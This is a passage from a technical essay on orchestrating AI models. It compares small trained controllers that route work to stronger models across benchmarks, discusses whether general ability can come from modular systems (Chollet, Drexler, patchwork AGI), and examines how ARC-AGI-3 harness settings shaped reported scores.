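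| Benchmark | GPT-5 alone | Orchestrator with first pool | Claude Opus 4.1 alone | Orchestrator with second pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 35.1 | 37.1 | 19.8 | 22.0 |
| τ²-Bench (calling functions) | 77.7 | 80.2 | 46.0 | 48.8 |
| FRAMES | 74.0 | 76.3 | 63.5 | 73.8 |

On Humanity's Last Exam and τ²-Bench, the orchestrator's score depends largely on the models in its pool. With each pool, it scores two to three points above the strongest model. When that model's score on Humanity's Last Exam falls by 15 points, the orchestrator's does too.

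On FRAMES, by contrast, the orchestrator lost only 2.5 points while the strongest model's score fell by 10.5. One likely reason is that factual questions depend heavily on search, and the search tools stayed the same. The orchestrator may also be better than Claude Opus 4.1 at deciding what to look up. If so, it adds some skill of its own on tasks where the main difficulty is finding information.

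Unfamiliarity with the second pool can't explain much of the drop on the exam, because the untrained controllers hadn't been trained on either pool and also did worse. Qwen3-8B fell from 30.6% to 12.6%. GPT-5 scored 16.4% as orchestrator of the second pool, less than half its score with basic tools alone.

### The Conductor

ToolOrchestra's controller decides one step at a time. *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller, the Conductor, that instead writes the whole plan before any module starts. The Conductor is a 7-billion-parameter model from the Japanese company Sakana AI. It directs seven workers, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.

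Its plan has up to five steps. For each step, it specifies a worker, an instruction in words and the earlier results that the worker may see. The last worker's output is the answer. For the purchasing office's message, a plan might look like this:

| Step | Worker | Instruction | Can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model 2 | Find every clause about late delivery, including any limit on the penalty | Nothing earlier |
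| 2 | Model 0 | Calculate the penalty for a delay of 12 days and apply any limit | Step 1 |
| 3 | Model 4 | Write to the supplier and state the amount | Steps 1 and 2 |

Writing this plan requires the knowledge that contracts often limit penalties, but the Conductor doesn't have to find the limit in this contract or understand its French. General knowledge of what tends to go wrong can therefore replace much of the specialist's work if the worker follows the instruction well.

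Nielsen and colleagues trained the Conductor on only 960 problems. A plan the system couldn't read got a reward of 0, a readable plan that led to a wrong answer got 0.5, and one that led to a right answer got 1. The workers had numbers instead of names, so that the Conductor would learn from results rather than reputations. It learned to use about two steps for the multiple-choice questions of MMLU and three or four for difficult programming problems.

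With no limit on how long the workers could reason, the Conductor averaged 77.3% over seven benchmarks, compared with 74.8% for GPT-5, the best single model. A seven-row lookup table that assigned each benchmark to its best single model would average 75.8% and achieve about 40% of the Conductor's gain over GPT-5, but writing the table would require knowing the results in advance. Some of the remaining margins are small. The lead on a set of 30 competition problems was 2.5 points, which is less than one problem, though Nielsen and colleagues averaged over repeated runs.

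Large models were also tested in the Conductor's place, without training for the job. Gemini 2.5 Pro, directing the three strongest workers, averaged 71.6% over four benchmarks, while the trained Conductor averaged 75.6%. Most of this difference came from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, where the Conductor scored 83.9% and Gemini 70.3%. The Conductor had trained on problems from an earlier edition of LiveCodeBench and had learned which workers were good at them. On the other three benchmarks, which it hadn't trained on, its average lead was only 0.9 points. So the small controller's advantage seems to come mostly from experience with particular workers on a particular kind of task.

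GPT-5 did better as a controller when it couldn't choose the weaker models. It averaged 70.0% with only the three strongest models available and 60.0% with all seven. One of its mistakes was to give the final check to a weak model, which often spoiled the answer's format.

### TRINITY

Another Sakana AI team, with several of the same members, made the controller much smaller. The system that Xu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *TRINITY*, describe uses a language model with 0.6 billion parameters to read the conversation. It throws away any text this model writes and uses only an internal vector, much as a mixture-of-experts gate does. A scoring layer with about 10,000 parameters turns the vector into ten scores, one for each of seven workers and one for each of three roles:

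- A thinker plans, splits up the task or criticises the work so far.
- A worker carries out a step.
- A verifier accepts the current answer or asks for a revision.

At each turn, the controller picks a model and a role. The process stops when a verifier accepts the answer or after five turns.

The controller is hard to train because the only feedback is whether the final answer was right, each attempt requires calls to expensive models, and each parameter has very little influence on the result. Xu and colleagues therefore used an evolutionary method. It creates a few dozen slightly different versions of the controller, tests each on some tasks, and combines them into the next version, giving more weight to those that did best.

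TRINITY solved 61% of the LiveCodeBench problems with short answers and little reasoning from the workers. In a similar set-up with the same seven models, GPT-5 solved 57.5% and the Conductor 64.3%. On three of its four main benchmarks, TRINITY came close to the oracle router's score, whereas routers that make a single choice stay far below it. But the oracle's score isn't an upper limit for TRINITY, because it can base its next choice on an earlier attempt, and a later model can correct an earlier one.

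Xu and colleagues state as a principle that the coordinator "need not be as capable as the underlying agents". TRINITY supports this, but largely because its controller does so little. In the purchasing office's case, the controller would choose which model reads the contract, but a model in the thinker role would split up the task and one in the verifier role would have to notice the cap. A supporter of the relocation objection can say that planning and checking still require strong models, which are merely called modules in TRINITY. This is fair, and it also shows why the design works, since the system needs strong models in its pool anyway and can use them for planning with some extra calls.

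### Evidence that a better controller helps

*E3-ORCH* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compares controllers of two sizes, trained the same way. The orchestrator sets an intermediate goal, plans and delegates the sub-tasks, and uses the results to set the next goal.

| Benchmark | 3-billion controller | 7-billion controller | 7-billion controller with GPT-5-mini as the executor |
|---|---|---|---|
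| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 32.3 | 35.0 | 73.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 28.7 | 31.5 | 63.8 |
| MATH500 | 85.4 | 90.4 | 98.0 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks in text) | 66.7 | 70.2 | 95.1 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 58.0 | 62.7 | 89.4 |
| GAIA (research questions) | 15.2 | 20.5 | 45.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5.1 | 7.8 | 26.2 |

The larger controller did better on all seven benchmarks, by 2.7 to 5.3 points, so the controller's ability matters and not every small model will do. But this doesn't show that a controller has to be as capable as its modules. In the first two columns, the executors (the models that carry out the sub-tasks) had 7 billion parameters, so the larger controller was no weaker than they were. The smaller controller presumably directed the same executors, and it still scored higher than an executor working alone with tools, which scored 16.7% on AIME 2024 and 77.0% on MATH500.

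A stronger executor made more difference than a larger controller on every benchmark. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger controller added 2.7 points, and using GPT-5-mini as the executor added another 18.4, although the controller had trained only with weaker executors. Only two controller sizes were compared, both small by current standards, so we can't tell how far this pattern extends.

Liu, Luo and colleagues also tested a version that plans the whole task at the start. It scored 6.0 points lower on maths, 5.8 lower on household and shopping tasks, and 3.9 lower on research, and used 27% to 85% more tokens. A controller that sees intermediate results doesn't have to plan as far ahead, which makes its job easier.

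In *AgentOrch*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied the same difference on 650 business procedures that use software such as Slack and Salesforce. In one condition, a model writes a complete workflow in advance, and a program then runs it without further help. In the other, the model sees the result of each action before it chooses the next. The main score combines how closely the actions match a reference run with whether they make the right changes.

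Deciding step by step was more accurate for every model. The gap was 40.7 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 8.5 for Claude Opus 5 with extended reasoning. But larger models in the same family didn't reliably write better workflows. Qwen2.5 scored 16.2% with 32 billion parameters and 9.9% with 72 billion. Deciding at every step also took about 23 times as many model calls for the three models on which Liu, Huang and colleagues compared the number of calls.

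They then let models revise a workflow after seeing how it ran, which raised the scores of all eight models tested, by 6.2 points on average. The gain was almost the same on inputs that weren't used in the feedback. In the three models they analysed in detail, 93% of the gain came from repairing initially invalid workflows, most of which had faulty arguments or references between steps. Error messages from a check before the run were enough to achieve three-quarters of the gain. Replanning therefore mainly helped models write the precise instructions that simple tools require, and helped much less with choosing a better strategy.

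Training on complete workflows also helped, raising Qwen3-4B from 13.8% to 27.2%. A small model can therefore partly learn to write workflows, but even the best of the trained models in the study scored far below a strong model that controlled the work step by step.

### Three explanations for the success of small controllers

Why a small controller succeeds matters for the relocation objection, on which a controller needs general understanding. If it succeeds by deferring to the strongest model, it needs almost no understanding of the task. If it succeeds by exploiting the models' different strengths, it needs some knowledge of which model suits which question. Decomposing tasks well comes closest to requiring general understanding.

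A high score alone can't separate these explanations, but controls that change one part of the system at a time can:

| Explanation | Control | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | Give the whole task to the strongest model, with the same tools and budget | The score hardly changes |
| Complementarity | Keep the plan, but use the strongest model for every step | The score falls |
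| Decomposition | Keep the workers and the number of calls, but replace each instruction with "solve the question" | The score falls |

The equal budget matters because a system that makes several calls also uses more tokens. With short answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 64.1% over four benchmarks and the Conductor averaged 72.4%. Giving Gemini five times as many tokens raised its average to 67.6%, which cut the Conductor's lead by about two-fifths.

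Deference explains most of what the untrained Qwen3-8B achieved on Humanity's Last Exam. It can't be the whole explanation for the trained systems, because ToolOrchestra's controller called GPT-5 in only about 40% of its steps on τ²-Bench and still scored slightly higher than GPT-5. A version of the Conductor that directed only open models also beat Claude Sonnet 4 by almost 10%, although each of those models has a lower average score than Claude.

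The Conductor provides the best evidence on whether models complement each other. Over three benchmarks of maths, code and science, GPT-5 alone averaged 68.6%. Plans in which GPT-5 did every step averaged 69.8%, and the full system averaged 72.9%. So about 1.2 points came from dividing up the work and 3.1 from using different models. Much of the 3.1 points came from using other models where GPT-5 is relatively weak, on one of the coding benchmarks and on the science questions. The controller could learn these weaknesses from the type of task, without understanding individual questions.

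Decomposition mattered more for complicated programming problems. When Nielsen and colleagues retrained the Conductor without letting it write instructions, its score on LiveCodeBench fell from 64.3% to 58.6%, while its scores on the other three benchmarks each fell by less than one point. A smaller Conductor with 3 billion parameters learned to pick the same workers as the larger one but did worse on LiveCodeBench, which Nielsen and colleagues attribute to weaker instructions. Choosing a worker may therefore require less ability than instructing it.

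The retraining makes this a careful test. If researchers swap the workers or instructions of a finished system, its score may fall just because the controller had adapted to the old ones. But retraining for every control takes a lot of compute.

Another approach, which takes less compute, is to change one detail of a plan and run it again. *COLLATOR* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains an orchestrator this way. It removes one link between workers, replaces one custom role with a generic one or assigns one step to a weaker model, then compares the new reward with the old. The comparison is meant to show which part of a plan deserves the credit, but the same edits could measure how much an orchestrator gains from its choice of models and how much from its instructions.

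### The modules are generalists

In all the systems where a small controller directs stronger models, the most important modules are generalists. GPT-5 can read a contract, do the sum and write the letter. If the controller assigns it only the sum but includes the contract, GPT-5 may still account for the contract's cap. Because the modules can do many kinds of task, the controller's mistakes do less harm and its instructions can be vague.

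These results therefore don't show that a small controller could get the same performance from narrow modules. ToolOrchestra's closest test of this gave Qwen3-8B search and a code interpreter but no other models, and it scored 4.7%. Qwen3-8B hadn't been trained as an orchestrator, so a fairer test would train it with those tools alone. AgentOrch is closer to a system of narrow modules, since its tools perform fixed operations and need exact inputs. Claude Opus 5 without extended reasoning scored only 46.4% there when it had to write the whole workflow in advance.

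Specialists may also add little when a pool already contains capable general models. Liu, Luo and colleagues replaced one of their two general executors with a model of the same size trained for maths, and gave the orchestrator more detailed descriptions of both. Scores on the three maths benchmarks rose by 0.2 to 1.3 points.

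## Tasks that no existing module covers

A controller that always picks the best available module will still fail at a task that no existing module can do. Such a task requires a new module or a new combination of modules, and producing either may take the general ability that the modules were meant to supply. Better routing therefore can't resolve this form of the relocation objection.

The purchasing office's system can receive three kinds of task:

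- A task is covered if one module can do it alone. The calculator covers 12 × 0.5%.
- A task is coverable by combination if no module can do it alone but some arrangement of them can. The letter about the late delivery needs the legal model, then the calculator, then the model that writes letters.
- A task is uncovered if the system can't do it with any arrangement of its modules that it could find in the time available. Suppose a supplier starts selling through an online auction with unpublished rules, so that buyers have to work out the rules by bidding. No module has learned them.

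Combining modules greatly extends what a small pool can do. Eight modules can form 8⁵ = 32,768 different five-step chains, even before the controller decides what each module receives. The Gradient's *Strong AI Requires Autonomous Building of Composable Models* argues that designers can't prepare for every situation, because situations are combinations of a nearly unlimited set of pieces. It uses the Sphex wasp as an example of a system that can't recombine what it has. The wasp leaves a stunned cricket at the edge of its nest while it checks inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket during the check, the wasp drags it back and checks again, up to 40 times.

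The boundary between the second and third kinds depends on the controller as well as the pool. Engineers can build any digital circuit from a single type of logic gate, so in principle a pool with enough of those gates covers every computation. But someone still has to design the circuit, which takes nearly all the skill. Philosophers met a similar difficulty in the domain integration problem, where the mind still has to combine the results after every module has done its job.

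### Skill and the ability to acquire it

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, rather than its skill at any particular task. Developers can raise a system's skill at a task to almost any level by building in knowledge or supplying more training data, so a high score on one task is weak evidence of how well the system would handle another.

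For example, two systems might both read a new customs form with 95% accuracy, one after training on 50,000 forms and the other after 20. They are equally skilled, but if they started with the same knowledge, the second learned far more efficiently. Chollet's full definition also accounts for the range of tasks and how much each one differs from what the system has already encountered.

Chollet concludes that "there is no task X such that skill at X demonstrates intelligence", unless X is learning new skills across a broad range of tasks. People tend to infer intelligence from skill because the inference works for humans. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it using abilities that would also help with other things. A chess program may have no such abilities, and the intelligence behind it may belong to its programmers.

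By this standard, adding a module to a collection of specialists raises the collection's skill but not its ability to handle tasks its designers didn't anticipate. Chollet associates the view of intelligence as a collection of special-purpose programs with Minsky's *The Society of Mind*. He thinks this view and its opposite, that the mind starts as a blank slate, are both probably wrong. But he accepts that skill is the right thing to measure if the task as specified is all the user wants. An office that only handles contracts, sums and letters, for example, has little reason to care how its system would learn to handle an auction.

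*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts efficient learning as one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it captures the whole intuitive notion. This is mostly a dispute about what "intelligence" means, and settling it wouldn't make the auction any easier. A criticism in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) matters more in practice. Chollet's approach relies on a particular class of abstract puzzles, so a test built from them may measure aptitude for those puzzles instead of general intelligence.

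Chollet's distinction applies to a system as a whole, so it doesn't rule out modular systems. A collection of specialists could acquire new skills efficiently if one of its parts made new specialists.

### Making new modules as a service

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes such a system, called Comprehensive AI Services. A service is a task that an AI system performs for a client, such as translating a text or designing an aircraft. One service is developing new services, and Drexler argues that this would give the system general intelligence without any single general agent.

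He pictures all possible tasks as a space and each service as a tile that covers part of it. A new task would then go through these steps:

1. The system turns the task into an embedding and looks for services with similar embeddings.
2. If a suitable service exists, it does the task.
3. If the task falls into a gap between tiles, a development service trains or adapts a model to fill the gap.
4. If that fails, the task goes to broader and more expensive research services, which can search for new network designs, training methods and data.

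A new service is slow and expensive only the first time it is used. If a general model handles a new customs form for $2 and a specialised module would do it for 10 cents, a module that costs $500 to develop pays for itself after 264 forms.

One objection is that a service able to develop any other service must already have general ability. Drexler replies that development divides into narrower jobs that separate services can do, such as choosing an architecture, selecting an algorithm and testing the result. He points to companies, where people trained in organic chemistry, finance and mechanical engineering work together on a chemical plant. The knowledge needed to coordinate them overlaps only a little with what each of them knows.

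This reply works when people already know how to divide the work. For the auction, something has to decide which bids would reveal the rules and what would count as having learned them, and no existing department does that. Drexler expected fundamental innovations and the definition of new search spaces to depend on human insight "for some time to come". In his 2019 scheme, people were therefore the last resort for tasks that no module covered.

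Drexler also cites Shazeer et al.'s mixture-of-experts layer as evidence that AI systems spontaneously learn to divide labour. This is weak evidence for his scheme, because no expert in such a layer can complete a task alone.

The auction may also close before anyone has trained a module for it. Drexler's answer is to pool experience. Self-driving cars can send their data to a central developer, which learns from millions of miles a day and returns an improved model to every car. Pooling works well when many copies of a system meet the same new situation, but it doesn't help the first buyer to enter the auction.

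AI development since 2019 has raised a different problem for Drexler's picture. He called generality "a challenge, not a default" and expected diminishing returns from extending one system to all of human knowledge. Developers have since trained single language models that read contracts, write programs and converse in dozens of languages. His scheme allows for such models because tiles can be any size. But if one tile covers most of the space, the tiling no longer explains much of the system's generality.

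### General ability in a group of agents

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind apply a similar idea to networks of AI agents, citing Drexler as a precedent. They use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean a system that can do any task humans can routinely do. Their "patchwork AGI hypothesis" is that AGI might first appear "through coordination in groups of sub-AGI individual agents with complementary skills and affordances".

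They write cautiously that AGI "may initially emerge" in this way and that the possibility deserves serious consideration. They don't claim that any present network has reached this level, and they report no experiment that tests the hypothesis.

Their main example is a financial report. Agent A delegates the search for news and company filings to agent B, agent C extracts the figures, agent D writes and runs code to analyse trends, and A combines the results. No agent could produce the report alone, but each part of the work was already within some agent's ability, so the task can be covered by combining existing agents.

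If no agent has the necessary skill, Tomašev and colleagues suggest that the group could split the task further, restate it or work on it together. These steps help if the missing skill is a combination of existing ones. The group could also hire human specialists for narrow jobs. Tomašev and colleagues would still count this as patchwork AGI in a weaker sense, provided that the agents set the objectives and coordinated the work.

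They also think the change could come suddenly if someone introduced a smarter orchestrator. The agents would stay the same and the general ability would arrive with the controller, much as the relocation objection predicts. They consider it "not inconceivable" that general ability could emerge without a central orchestrator, through agents that find one another and borrow or buy skills. Each agent would then have to recognise which skill it lacked and which other agent could supply it, so the controller's work would be spread over the network.

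### Whether training finds the right modules

Before a system can recombine its modules, each module has to do a distinct job. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, tested whether ordinary training produces such modules. They invented tasks made of known rules, so they knew exactly how an ideal network would divide the work. In the simplest version, a network receives two random numbers and a label c that indicates which rule applies, and it has to compute

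y = α_c x₁ + β_c x₂.

Each rule has its own values of α and β. The tasks had between 2 and 32 rules, and every modular network had as many modules as there were rules. Mittal and colleagues trained about 20,000 networks of four types:

| Type | How it divides the work |
|---|---|
| Monolithic | One network handles every rule |
| Modular | Training determines which modules to use, based on the numbers and the label |
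| Modular, label only | Training determines which modules to use, based on the label alone |
| Ideal | The researchers assign one module to each rule |

The ideal networks did best in most comparisons, and their advantage was largest when there were many rules. The ordinary modular networks usually beat the monolithic ones, but often only slightly. With few rules, the monolithic networks did about as well, and sometimes better.

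The modular networks fell short because their modules didn't specialise properly. Some modules handled several rules while others went unused. One of the measures of this problem is

C = 1 − R × (the least-used module's share of the work),

where R is the number of modules. If four modules each do a quarter of the work, C is 0, and if one of them is never used, C is 1. The problem got worse as the number of rules increased, and it persisted in networks whose choice of module depended only on the label.

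This result is striking because the controller's task was so easy. A label identified the rule, the training data were unlimited, and a perfect division of labour was possible, but the networks didn't learn it. The networks were small and are now old, so the result doesn't set a limit on current systems. Mittal and colleagues tested them on more widely spread numbers and on sequences of different lengths, but never on a rule that was missing from training.

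Later tests put more weight on new combinations. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) surveys three generations of puzzles based on Chollet's ideas. The second, ARC-AGI-2, was designed so that a solver has to combine several rules in one puzzle. The winner of its 2025 competition, which limited computing resources, scored 24.03%, compared with 55.5% for the winner of the 2024 competition on the first generation. Larger models working outside those limits have since done much better on both generations.

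### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the third generation, is a more direct test of tasks that no module covers. It consists of turn-based games that come with no instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal, learn how the game responds to each action and plan a series of moves. The games avoid language and outside knowledge, so a module for French law or arithmetic would be of little use. The unpublished auction rules pose the same kind of problem.

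The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with humans. The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, tested the games on members of the public and reports that humans can solve all of them. In March 2026, the leading AI systems scored below 1%.

Those results are out of date. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026 the model scored 62.7% on unpublished games with one set of supporting software and 99.9% with another. With the second set and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, since the games are small, follow fixed rules and have definite goals.

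Counting actions measures how much experience Astra needed within a game, which is part of what Chollet wanted to measure, but it leaves out the experience Astra gained in training. If OpenAI trained the model on many similar games, some of its efficiency came from that training rather than from an ability to generalize, and we can't tell how much from the score.

### Tools that an agent writes for itself

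Some agents deal with an unfamiliar game by writing the modules they lack. Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, tested a system on the 25 public games in which a coding model writes a Python program that simulates the game. The system then works as follows:

1. It runs the program on earlier moves and compares the predictions with what actually happened.
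2. The coding model corrects any errors and tries to make the program simpler.
3. The system uses the program to plan, then carries out the plan in the game.

Rodionov wrote the controller as a fixed script with no game-specific information. He calls the results preliminary evidence for the approach. The system resembles a small version of Drexler's scheme, because a general model develops a narrow module on demand and a simple procedure uses it.

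*PRO-LONG* (2026) adds a log of past actions to a basic coding agent, which can search the log with code. In one game, an agent wrote a script to replay every recorded action through its own simulator, found where the predictions differed from the real boards, and revised a rule. With a limit of 500 actions per game, PRO-LONG came within two to four points of the strongest earlier software for such agents, at less than a quarter of the token cost. The comparison tests the whole design, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of the tools that agents write themselves.

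When ARC Prize ran Astra in PRO-LONG, the model built a different set of tools for each game. In a maze with guards, it started with a program for finding routes. As it met new features of the maze, it added programs for combat and moving patrols, and another to check its predictions against the game. In longer runs, the tools grew into small libraries made for a single game.

The relocation objection is partly right here. The same general model detected that it lacked a tool, wrote one and decided when to use it, so the controller still did the hardest work. But the tools removed some of the difficulty. Once Astra had expressed the patrols' movements as a rule, an ordinary search program could search thousands of possible routes without error, much as a calculator does arithmetic after a model has written the expression.

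The games also suit this method unusually well because they are deterministic, so an agent can check a simulator against every earlier move. A rule that passes this check may still be wrong about a feature that hasn't appeared yet, but it won't fail at random. In the auction, rival bidders may change their behaviour from one day to the next, so a program that fits every past bid may still mispredict the next one.

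### Why the same model scored 62.7% and 99.9%

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and determines what the model receives at each step. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations (compaction) so that earlier work remains available.

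| Astra's reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Very high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different reasoning settings. At the maximum setting, the gap is 35.9 points, and the Adapter run cost $17,332 while the Standard run cost $26,098. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored higher with no reasoning in the Adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness.

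OpenAI had already found a similar effect in an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and used compaction, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and produced about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in high scores for its own models, but ARC Prize's results for Astra support the same conclusion.

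These comparisons show that a general model may fail at an unfamiliar task because the surrounding software discards what the model has just learned. Retained reasoning and compaction changed together, so the comparisons don't show how much each contributed to the gain. A better model also made a large difference without the Adapter, since Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7% in the Standard harness.

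The results also aren't evidence that specialised modules can handle unfamiliar tasks. The Adapter adds memory, but it has no specialised module for mazes or moving patrols, and no router that chooses among different models. Su and colleagues tested ToolOrchestra with an unfamiliar pool of models, but the kinds of task were still familiar. A direct test would use games that the modules' designers had never seen, give one model the same memory in every run, and vary only whether it had ready-made modules, such as a route finder.
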